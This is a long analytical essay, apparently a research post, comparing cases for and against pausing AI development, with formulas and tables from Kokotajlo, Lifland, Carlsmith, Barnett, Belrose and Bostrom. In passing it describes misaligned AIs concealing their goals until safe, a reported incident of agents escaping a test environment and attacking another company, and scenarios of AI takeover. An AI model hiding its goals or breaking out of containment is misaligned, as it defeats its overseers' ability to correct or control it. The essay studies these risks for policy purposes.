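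The argument is for people who think a 15 percent risk is far too high. Someone content to halve the risk can accept both premises and still settle for a short pause.

### Why a year or two might not be enough

Kokotajlo gave his reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. A capable AI that has picked up the wrong goals may realize this and hide them until it no longer has to, so developers cannot simply test for the worst failures and fix whatever they find. He also expects several design changes between today's systems and superintelligence. Any of them could force developers to stop and redo their training runs, and those delays add up.

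Safer methods may also slow a company down. Today's models reason largely in written text, which people can read. In Kokotajlo's example, a model that instead passed its internal representations forward directly might be five times more efficient but much harder to monitor.

He thinks the work will probably take more than a year and that human researchers alone probably could not finish it in ten. A decade might be enough if the researchers first managed to build honest AI researchers of about human ability. He finds it plausible that a billion of these, thinking a hundred times faster than people, would solve the problem in a few years.

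The claim that only many years of agreed restraint are enough is a judgment, and the evidence for it is indirect. Kokotajlo and his interviewer discussed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that developers cannot reliably control their current systems, but much weaker evidence about whether fixing this will take two years or twenty.

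Under the doubling rule used earlier for short pauses, cutting the risk from 30 percent to 3 percent would take tens of thousands of years. Many years of restraint can make the risk very small only if additional research time reduces risk much faster than that rule implies, for instance because researchers eventually find a solution that also holds for stronger systems. Kokotajlo thinks they probably would find one. Someone who expects steadily shrinking returns to research has much more reason to want the first two years of a pause than the next eight.

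### How little time one country can gain

If the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead is right, a US government unwilling to fall behind China can gain about a year at most. The measures under discussion in late 2026 would gain less. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group modeled this rule, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The median delay in the model was about 2 months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, but both distributions were wide.

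Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period. If it kept this up throughout the takeoff, the model gives delays of about two and four weeks. Postponing a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He supports the waiting period and would like it to be longer, but he wants an agreement with China mainly because these delays fall so far short of many years.

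### *AI 2040* and its branches

The scenario recommends a plan called Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They stop AI development for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other, then let it continue cautiously. Without the deal, companies would have built both AI as good as the top human experts and superintelligence in 2030. Under the deal, AI reaches that expert level in the mid-2030s. The governments then halt all further gains in capability until researchers have solved alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

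Kokotajlo wants to stop at that level because he thinks people could probably control such AIs with fairly ordinary methods, while the AIs would still be good enough to do research. First, AIs from different companies would monitor one another, and teams would keep attacking the monitoring system to find its weaknesses. Researchers would then change the training, and redesign the models if necessary, until they had expert-level AIs that were honest in every situation they could check. Those AIs would look for methods that also work in situations nobody has tested. If they failed, the halt would continue, so the work finishes in 2040 in the story, but that year is not a deadline.

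AI would keep spreading through the economy in the meantime, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs. Plan A would therefore trade years of ongoing risk from enormous numbers of expert-level AIs for less dangerous later steps. If the control methods failed, the long halt would itself be high-risk.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of the interview, report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. He considers loss of control "more likely than not" if the race continues, so by his figures Plan A would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points. Lifland expects a verified international slowdown to reduce it by 47 points, from 75 percent to 28. Both estimates are guesses by people who helped design the plan, and "total catastrophe" may cover more than a takeover by AI.

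Lifland's other estimates cover three more branches of the scenario: the race (Plan D), a slowdown short enough to keep the United States ahead of China (Plan C), and the same slowdown combined with sabotage of Chinese AI (Plan B). In the remaining branch, Plan S, governments shut down the development of new AI systems, but people can keep using existing ones. When his interviewer asked him to compare Plan S with Plan A, Kokotajlo gave no probability of catastrophe for Plan S.

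He prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he doubts that a complete shutdown would last, and he expects a full-speed race once it collapsed. A secret project would also have time to overtake everyone else if they had all stopped. He would lean toward Plan S if he were convinced that countries could keep such a deal for decades. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A commenter there wanted heavy limits on the supply of chips, which he thought could alone gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

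By the authors' own estimates, agreeing to restraint for about a decade leaves a large part of the danger in place, and a risk of 28 percent, or even 15, is not very small. Lifland's figure does allow for clumsy versions of the plan, and the halt could last longer than it does in the story. Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A failed, the most likely reason would be that regulators had approved an AI they wrongly believed was safe, probably in the early years, when they had the least experience. The next most likely reason is that the deal would break down.

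The group has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Around ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. In roughly two of those that failed, governments limited computing power for years without opening up the research. They learned little about alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. The exercises may be useful evidence about how governments would behave, but not about how hard alignment is, because in the group's standard exercise the player in charge of the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

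### Near-certain catastrophe and a halt with no end date

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt. The title of his 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies a very high baseline risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), other MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that would stop dangerous AI advances while keeping current, safe applications available. The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without risking human extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. Lifland links to this draft as an example of Plan S.

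Kokotajlo's impression is that people at MIRI expect Plan A to fail before its most useful stage. They think decision makers would approve expert-level AIs that only appeared to be aligned, so the rest of the plan would rely on an untrustworthy research workforce.

With a baseline close to 100 percent, almost any delay is worthwhile. Suppose that superintelligence built today would kill everyone with probability P and save everyone otherwise, and that a share d of people die each year from other causes. After a year's wait, 1 − d of today's people are still alive, and each of them then survives with probability 1 − P + g, where g is how far the risk has fallen. Somebody who counts only the survival of people now alive breaks even when

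g = (1 − P) × d / (1 − d)

With d at 1 percent, the risk has to fall by 0.9 percentage points a year if P is 10 percent, but by only 0.01 points if P is 99 percent. At 99 percent, the people who die during the wait lose very little, because AI had only a 1 percent chance of saving them. If an extra year of life counts for anything, waiting is then better even when nobody learns anything, since the alternative is almost certainly death for everyone.

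None of this shows how much risk a year of waiting removes. A 99 percent risk corresponds to a summed hazard of 4.6. If safety research halved that hazard every year, the risk would fall to 13 percent after five years and 1 percent after about nine. If research removed a tenth of the hazard each year, the risk would still be 93 percent after five years and would take 58 years to reach 1 percent. Both paths start from 99 percent, so a person can be nearly certain of catastrophe without a view on how long the halt should last. Yudkowsky's guess of thirty years or more from 2023 gives a length for the halt, but not the probability of catastrophe after shorter ones.

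Someone who thinks the baseline risk is very high may still expect little from Plan A. One commenter on the announcement put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if AI research continued in anything like its present form. He thought that closely regulating the companies while letting them continue would hardly lower that chance, and he wanted a blanket ban on new models.

### Restraint with conditions

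Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint but does not think that only many years of it would help. In the tenth essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, he argues that if humanity can survive some realistic cases only by slowing down a great deal, then people who rule out slowing down are in effect planning to die in those cases. He wants governments and companies to prepare now so that they can stop if the evidence calls for it. He thinks even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

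Carlsmith also disputes the common assumption that each country will want to race whatever the other does. In his invented example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. Racing makes sense in this example if the rival is racing, but it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk if the rival is holding back.

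A country might place no value on extinction and value the outcome of mutual restraint halfway between a world it runs and one its rival runs. Such a country does better to wait unless it values the rival-run world less than about 11 percent as much as its own. An agreement could therefore be partly self-enforcing, but only if both governments believe the danger is real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe this will race anyway, and Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't currently take loss of control very seriously.

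Carlsmith concedes that restraint can do harm, including to safety. An international regime strong enough to restrain every country may concentrate power over AI in a few hands. Restraint may also let authoritarian states gain ground. A badly run attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and an overhang could build up that society has not adapted to. He accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits of the available policies even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. He also rejects the idea that people worried about AI should drop technical safety research and campaign almost entirely for restraint. A halt that ends only when researchers know how to proceed safely depends on that research.

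### Discounting for the chance of adoption

Semafor wrote that Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Its authors also think it unlikely, putting the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 percent. Multiplying that chance by Lifland's 47-point reduction gives an expected reduction of about 2 to 9 points compared with a race.

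This discount is fair in a forecast of how much risk the plan will remove, but it does not make the plan less effective if governments adopt it. It is also the wrong discount for someone choosing what to campaign for, who needs to know how much a campaign would change the odds of adoption. On Lifland's figures, each percentage point added to the probability of an international slowdown reduces risk by 0.47 points, compared with 0.20 for domestic regulation. Domestic regulation is therefore the better cause if the same effort raises its probability by more than 2.35 times as many points. That seems quite possible, since it needs the consent of only one government.

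Restraint at home doesn't necessarily rule out an international agreement. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks this is more realistic and more likely to make Beijing take the request seriously, though it would help China catch up a little. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate for Plan A or Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would fall back on Plan B, which he rates at 50 percent. By his estimates, a failed negotiation still leaves the world better off than a race, as long as the United States doesn't lose too much of its lead in the attempt.

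Kokotajlo also argues that what is politically possible can change quickly. In the tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players have quite often agreed to shut AI down, though usually after an AI has escaped and too late to help. Plan A's agreement could also come too late, because the two countries reach it in 2029 and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. By his forecast, the fastest part of AI development is about as likely as not to begin before the agreement.

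## The case that a pause changes the risk little or raises it

Critics of a pause make two different claims about risk. Matthew Barnett thinks delay would hardly change the probability of catastrophe, because safety researchers would achieve little in the extra time. Nora Belrose thinks a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Either claim could be true without the other. A pause might allow valuable research but still raise the risk overall, for instance by letting reckless developers take the lead, or it might produce no useful research and do no harm.

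### Barnett's low estimate

In his 2025 exchange with Greenblatt, Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce existential risk "beyond a tiny amount". He did not say how small "tiny" was, and he acknowledged that he had said little to justify the claim.

A year earlier, he had replied to Kokotajlo that a baseline not much higher than 10 percent leaves little room for a double-digit improvement. That follows from arithmetic, no matter how productive safety research is. His statement to Greenblatt, by contrast, expresses a belief about safety research that someone with a baseline of 90 percent could share. The table shows the arithmetic for three baselines, using 12 percent for "not much higher than 10".

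| Baseline | Points removed if a pause halves the risk | Share of the risk a pause must remove to gain 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (Barnett, extinction within thirty years) | 2 | more than all of it |
| 12% (Barnett, doom) | 6 | 83% |
| 30% (Greenblatt, takeover by misaligned AI) | 15 | 33% |

A pause can be worthwhile even if the baseline risk is low. In 2024 Barnett estimated that a pause would break even if it reduced risk by about 0.7 percentage points a year. He thought a pause could plausibly do this, though he was skeptical of the proposed mechanisms. If a two-year pause halved his 4 percent baseline, it would remove 2 points, more than the 1.4 needed to break even. His opposition therefore depends much more on his opinion of the research than on his baseline.

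In January 2026, Barnett gave a fuller statement under his own name in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026), writing that delay "would not meaningfully lower this risk". He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points and reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. These examples don't show what he would decide for reductions between 0.1 and 10 points per year of delay, where most of the disputed estimates lie. With a baseline of 4 percent, no delay could achieve the ten-point reduction in his first example.

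### Why Barnett expects little from the research

Barnett's main reason is that safety research depends on feedback, which a pause would interrupt. Developers build a system, people use it, problems appear and the next version fixes them. In 2025 he added that, as far as he could tell, the theoretical research popular on LessWrong had done almost nothing to make existing systems safe.

In the 2026 essay, Barnett supports this with the history of planes, cars, elevators, electrical systems and anesthesia. He argues that these became safer because people used them widely and learned what went wrong, and that abstract reasoning and laboratory experiments contributed much less. He sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want and following their developers' guidelines. He knows of no evidence that this good behavior is deceptive, though he grants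 that deception is logically possible.

The history is good evidence that people learn things from use that they miss in the laboratory. But a crash kills at most the people in and around one plane, and engineers can then study the wreckage. Learning from failures works less well if a single failure could be irreversible. A pause on more capable systems would also let people keep learning from existing ones, as airlines learned a great deal by flying the same aircraft for years. In the comments under the essay, titotal agreed that people learn to adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. On that reasoning, Barnett's argument supports slower development about as well as faster development.

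Greenblatt thought Barnett's low opinion of theoretical research had no clear implication for pausing. If work done in advance is worth little, more of the useful work has to happen once powerful AI exists, which is when Greenblatt wants the pause. He conceded that one field's poor record might also be a reason to expect less from safety research generally.

Barnett also doubts that avoiding an AI takeover now would keep humans in control permanently. Replying to a commenter, Denkenberger, Barnett suggested that it might only postpone the loss of control by a period that is very short on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually but objected that Barnett was treating this as certain. Even a small chance of keeping control would matter enormously to someone who cares about the far future. This dispute is about how much a given reduction in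 risk is worth over billions of years, not whether a pause could lower the probability of catastrophe in the next thirty years, the period Barnett's 4 percent covers.

### Belrose on lost feedback

Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* starts from the same concern about feedback. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could "already align pretty well". Users could still trick GPT-4 into harmful answers, but she counted this as a lack of robustness rather than misalignment, since well-meaning people are also easy to fool.

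Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose thought most of this work achieved very little and some of it spread misleading ideas. She expected another "winter" in alignment research if development stopped. She also considered alignment and capabilities almost inseparable, because methods such as training on human feedback improve both.

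The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no general system to study. During a pause they would have the best one yet built, along with any money and staff that companies moved over from capabilities work. The few researchers Scott Alexander asked in 2023 still had plenty to do on GPT-4. A later pause would leave the field with a more useful system to study than that.

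Belrose also gave a reason to think the danger is smaller than many people fear. Developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the whole network toward better performance. Belrose argued that it would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan does not improve the model's ratings. A commenter objected that existing tools could not distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. Belrose agreed that the question was whether good behavior carries over to new situations, and found the evidence from language models encouraging. If she is right, the baseline risk is low and a pause could remove less of it, but that would not show that a pause is harmful.

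She did not quantify the loss of feedback and acknowledged that a pause might be good for alignment research on balance. If so, her conclusion that a pause would still be bad for humanity depends on the other mechanisms.

### Safety research since 2023

Companies have kept building stronger models, so nobody has seen how alignment research progresses when frontier models stop improving. The existing record covers only research that had a stronger system to study every few months.

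Some of the evidence favors Belrose. By Greenblatt's count, none of the 32 highest-rated posts about AI on LessWrong in 2024 was theoretical research, and about seven were empirical. The field once had only theory and has since moved to experiments, as one would expect if good models make experiments worthwhile. But the count measures what one website's readers liked, not whether the experiments made anything safer. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is perhaps better evidence, because researchers working only with GPT-4 would have had little chance of observing hundreds of agents cooperating in a break-in.

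Investigators of the same incident needed access to the agents responsible, but not to stronger ones. A pause the following week would still have left them with everything there was to study. So there is fairly good evidence that safety research needs advanced systems, but it does not show that the research needs developers to keep building more capable ones.

Steady access to stronger systems has not been enough either. The 2026 LessWrong post *Have we already lost* judges that ambitious technical safety research has "(largely) not paid out". One of its examples is ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a network computes its answers and was still a major area of investment in 2024. This counts against Belrose's suggestion that alignment does well when capabilities advance. It is also a problem for supporters of a pause, who need research to produce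 results in the time they gain. They can answer that researchers kept having to start again on new models, but that is a guess about what a pause would change.

Some people who want an immediate halt to AI development accept part of Belrose's point. One LessWrong commenter thinks no short pause in the past few years would have been useful on its own, and would have supported one mainly to make later pauses more likely. Another argued that if safety research works only on the newest models, it probably won't carry over to models much stronger than the next generation. That is a reason to look for more general results during a pause, but also to doubt that a short pause would produce them. None of this measures how quickly researchers run out of things to learn from a fixed model, which is what Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about.

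### Less careful developers and faster progress afterward

Most of *AI pause will likely backfire* assumes a pause in the United States and many of its allies while other countries continue. Belrose expected the following:

- Illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad and take less care than legal ones.
- The researchers least concerned about safety would go to work for companies in countries without a pause, often without leaving home.
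- Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead.
- Legal laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.
- Safety research might need official approval, which would slow it down.
- Countries inside the pause would be tempted to attack those outside it.

She gave no probability for any of these and no estimate of the risk they would add. Whether a pause raises the overall risk depends on both. In an invented example, the risk is 20 percent without a pause, 10 percent with a pause that holds, and 40 percent with a pause that lets a less careful developer take the lead. The pause then raises the overall risk if the chance of losing the lead in this way is more than one in three. If losing the lead raised the risk only to 25 percent, that chance would have to exceed two in three.

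One reply to the concern about rivals is to include them in the pause, or to pause only for as long as one's lead lasts. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use controls on computing power to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much less confident that this would work for decades. He calculates that if algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a halted frontier in a little over two years, though a pause would probably slow that improvement too.

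Other supporters describe a national pause as a stopgap until the rest of the world joins. Belrose replied to one of them that they could not assume a national pause would lead to a global one, and had to say whether it would be worse than no pause if it didn't. This seems right, since an estimate for a national pause should average over both outcomes. Most of the large published reductions assume success.

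Belrose's remaining mechanism is an overhang, in which chips improve during a pause and developers could use all of the improvement at once when it ends. She expected the computing power that a given sum buys to double every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. If chip development continued during a pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Existing models would also become more capable during the pause, because cheaper computing lets a model try many answers and check its own work.

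These are the essay's only figures on the size of any mechanism, and they are about hardware. Belrose did not estimate how much danger a 16-fold jump would add. At the same doubling rate, the increase would be about 15 percent over six months and 74 percent over two years, so the objection is much weaker against short pauses. A gradual restart would help further, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage one and noted that, even then, the computing power available for training would rise faster than without a pause.

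The jump matters so much in her argument because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, in which AI improves too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. She expected progress to be gradual unless a pause disturbed it. Greenblatt also fears a fast takeoff, but he expects one by default and wants a pause to slow it down.

Events since 2023 have moved somewhat closer to what Greenblatt expected. *Have we already lost* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has kept growing exponentially, or even faster, and says nobody can rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. Belrose's forecast of gradual progress hasn't failed, because steady exponential growth is not the sudden jump she feared. But if AI research is about to speed itself up, there may be little gradual progress left for a pause to disrupt.

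### The power needed to enforce a pause

Even a pause that every country joined could do harm. Belrose thought that the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. Barnett called some proposals too authoritarian or even totalitarian, and in 2025 he gave this as a separate reason to oppose even a pause that slightly reduced existential risk. Neither gave a probability of tyranny with or without a pause.

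Carlsmith shares the worry, mainly about rival countries. Within one country, a regulator could approve AI systems while companies went on competing, just as regulators certify planes without building any. This is much harder between rival countries, because an international body could judge whether an American system was safe only if the Americans showed it their methods, and they would expect those methods to reach China at once. Countries might therefore merge their work into one project, or one country might use military superiority to enforce the rules. Either would concentrate a great deal of power. Detecting secret research on algorithms would also take far more intrusive surveillance than counting chips.

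He suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving the rules an expiry date. He does not try to work out whether restraint makes concentrated power more or less likely overall.

Greenblatt thinks a well-timed slowdown would make it less likely, provided that takeoff would otherwise be fast. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, a very small group could gain enormous power before anyone else had time to react. A slowdown would give people time to notice and to set up controls against threats such as an AI-enabled coup. He thinks this benefit substantially outweighs the downsides of enforcing a slowdown of one or two years. He gave no figures either, and his argument covers only short slowdowns. A ban lasting decades would need enforcers the whole time, long after it had postponed the danger of a sudden seizure of power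 during takeoff.

By definition, most estimates of a pause's effect exclude the risk that enforcing it leads to permanent tyranny. Greenblatt's estimate of a halving covers only the risk that misaligned AI seizes power, not the risk of a permanent dictatorship run by people. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a pause that cuts takeover risk by 15 percentage points is still worthwhile unless enforcing it adds 15 points of tyranny risk, which would be a very large effect for a two-year measure. But if a pause cuts takeover risk by only a tenth of a point, an equal increase in tyranny risk would cancel the benefit. Someone who shares Barnett's view of safety research could therefore conclude that a pause raises the overall risk even if they think enforcement adds only slightly to the risk of tyranny.

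## The case for waiting only while risk falls faster than people die

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence that did what people wanted might save most of them. Anyone who believes this has to count those deaths against a pause, even if the pause works as planned. Bostrom builds his 2026 working paper around this argument. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding when to have a dangerous operation. A more skillful surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die first.

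Bostrom counts only people now alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later, and it can justify much longer waits. Bostrom planned to analyze both but left the impersonal view for future work that, he says, "might never get done". He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

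He defines P as the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone or, more generally, the expected share of people it would kill. This definition of catastrophe is narrower than most, because a takeover that killed nobody would not add to P.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person about 40 more years, roughly the gap between the world's life expectancy at birth and its median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

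(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever P is below about 97 percent. The threshold is high because the assumed benefit is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he warned that it would be "highly misleading" to say the model shows that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. The model leaves out how people feel about gambling with the years they already expect to have, and how the gains and losses are distributed. It also has little bearing on a temporary pause, because someone who pauses can still launch later, at a lower risk.

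### The break-even rule

For the choice of when to launch, let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Bostrom treats both as constant. If the launch comes after t years, a person now alive can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance of surviving it, and then by the 1/m1 years that a survivor can expect.

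Now suppose that everyone still alive at that point waits one more short moment. They gain that moment of ordinary life, and the launch becomes slightly safer. But a few of them die during the wait and lose their chance at a very long life. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero balances the gains against the loss, and shows that waiting pays as long as

yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

With m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400, the risk has to fall by about 1.2 percentage points a year to justify waiting when P is 50 percent, by 1.9 points when it is 20 percent and by 2.3 points when it is 5 percent. The required fall is larger when the launch is safer because people who die waiting lose a better chance of surviving the launch.

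If research removes a constant share of the remaining risk, the yearly fall is r × P, where r is the continuous rate of decline. The best time to launch is then when

P = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0)

For example, if research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the launch should come when P reaches 18.6 percent. This takes about 8 months from a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent. Both waits match the formula in the paper's appendix and Bostrom's table of optimal delays. The rest of the table also matches the formula, except that it lists 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year. This is presumably a copying error, since 14.3 is the correct value in the neighboring cell for 80 percent.

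Bostrom credits an earlier, simpler condition to Binder's 2021 *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing by the same percentage each year as the background rate of extinction. Bostrom's rule takes the same form if m1 is zero, but it uses a 2.5 percent yearly chance that an individual dies, while Binder's example uses a 0.1 percent yearly chance that humanity dies out. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, Binder's condition means waiting until P is about 1 percent, and Bostrom's means launching when P is almost 19 percent.

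The 2.5 percent is also questionable for short pauses. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Bostrom's higher rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years only because it stays constant, but people now alive will die slowly at first and much faster some decades from now. For a pause of a year or two, the current death rate is more relevant. Using it lowers the break-even rate to about 0.3 points a year at a risk of 50 percent, 0.5 at 20 percent and 0.6 at 5 percent, around a quarter of the figures above. The 8-month wait in the example would become several years. These break-even rates are close to the 0.7 points a year that Barnett estimated in 2024.

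### Why very fast and very slow progress both favor an early launch

This table applies the rule, with Bostrom's death rates, to a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 18 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 31 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 47 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 49 |

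When safety research progresses very slowly, people die faster than the launch gets safer, so waiting loses more life than it saves. If the starting risk is 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if research removes at least 2.3 percent of the remaining risk each year. A short wait removes nearly all the risk when progress is very fast, so waiting longer adds little. The wait is longest, about 9.6 years, when research removes around 8 percent of the remaining risk each year.

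The best wait is many decades long only when the starting risk is extreme and progress is slow. At 99 percent risk and progress of 0.1 percent a year, it is 58 years. With no progress, someone facing a 99 percent risk should never launch, because a 1 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth less than 40 years for certain.

The rates of safety progress in the left-hand column are assumptions. Bostrom calculates how long to wait at a given rate, but he does not estimate the rate itself. His own table runs from no progress to 99 percent a year, and he calls some of these values "perhaps unrealistically extreme". The 47-point reduction in the fourth row follows from assuming that research halves the risk every year, so it is not evidence that a four-year pause would reduce risk by that much.

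Still, the rule helps show why Greenblatt and Barnett could disagree about pausing even if they agreed on the value of every life. Greenblatt expects a good two-year pause to cut a 30 percent risk in half, which is 7.5 points a year. Bostrom's rule requires only about 2 points a year, so if Greenblatt is right, even someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive should want that pause. (Greenblatt's estimate is for a takeover, which might not kill everyone, but 7.5 is well above 2.) In Barnett's example, a ten-year delay lowers extinction risk by one point, or 0.1 points a year, which is too little to justify the delay under the rule.

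### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculation so far treats a year of life a thousand years from now as equal to next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom adds a yearly discount rate ρ. The risk at which to launch becomes

P = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0 + ρ)

With no discounting, the life that follows a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as the life people already expect. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it is worth only 1.8 times as much. People who discount should therefore wait longer, because the smaller gain is a poor reason to take a large risk of dying now.

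He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and finally that people are averse to risk. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this aversion with a utility curve whose shape comes from health-economics research on how people value length of life. Each row below the second keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and the starting risk is again 50 percent.

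| What people value | Wait at 1% progress a year | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When research halves the risk every year, these choices change the wait by less than nine months, but when it cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, they make the difference between launching today and waiting 29 years. So people who expect fast safety progress have less reason to argue about discount rates.

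Making life after launch even better has a limited effect on how long people should wait. If it were infinitely better, they would want to get there quickly, but they would also care more about surviving the launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent, they should still wait three and a half years, until the risk falls to about 34 percent.

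A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much better life is after launch. If life is no better than now, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years, again with 10 percent progress. If life is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people dislike putting off the improvement.

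The best date also differs from person to person. Under the simple rule, if the risk is 50 percent, waiting makes sense for someone with ten years left to live only if the risk falls by at least 4.9 points a year, compared with 0.8 points for someone with 60 years left. Older, sicker and poorer people should therefore generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should also aim for an earlier date.

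He rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would favor waiting, since the young would have the most to lose. He thinks people value extra years less in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

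### Pausing once the system exists

Because nobody can launch superintelligence today and safety research will not progress at a steady rate, Bostrom divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system with AGI-level abilities is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and deployment at scale. This pause comes late, when developers have already built the dangerous system and are holding it back while they work on it.

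He assumes that safety research goes moderately well in Phase 1, when researchers can study only the system's predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as they run out of easy problems.

| Stage of the pause | Risk removed per year | Total removed by the end |
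|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| Next year | 25% | 48% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% | 60% or 69% |
| After that | 2% | – |

A pause of 1.3 years thus removes almost half of the risk, which is similar to the estimates from Greenblatt and Kokotajlo for short, well-timed pauses. This does not confirm their estimates, because they judged that the early months of a late pause would be unusually productive, and Bostrom assumes the same to see what follows.

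He works through eight scenarios, assuming a 3 percent discount rate, a doubling in quality of life and moderate risk aversion. The next table shows four of them. The risk at the top of each column is the risk of launching today, before any Phase 1 research.

| Phase 1 | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System ready now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
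| 5 years, 5% progress a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years, 5% progress a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, 10% progress a year | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

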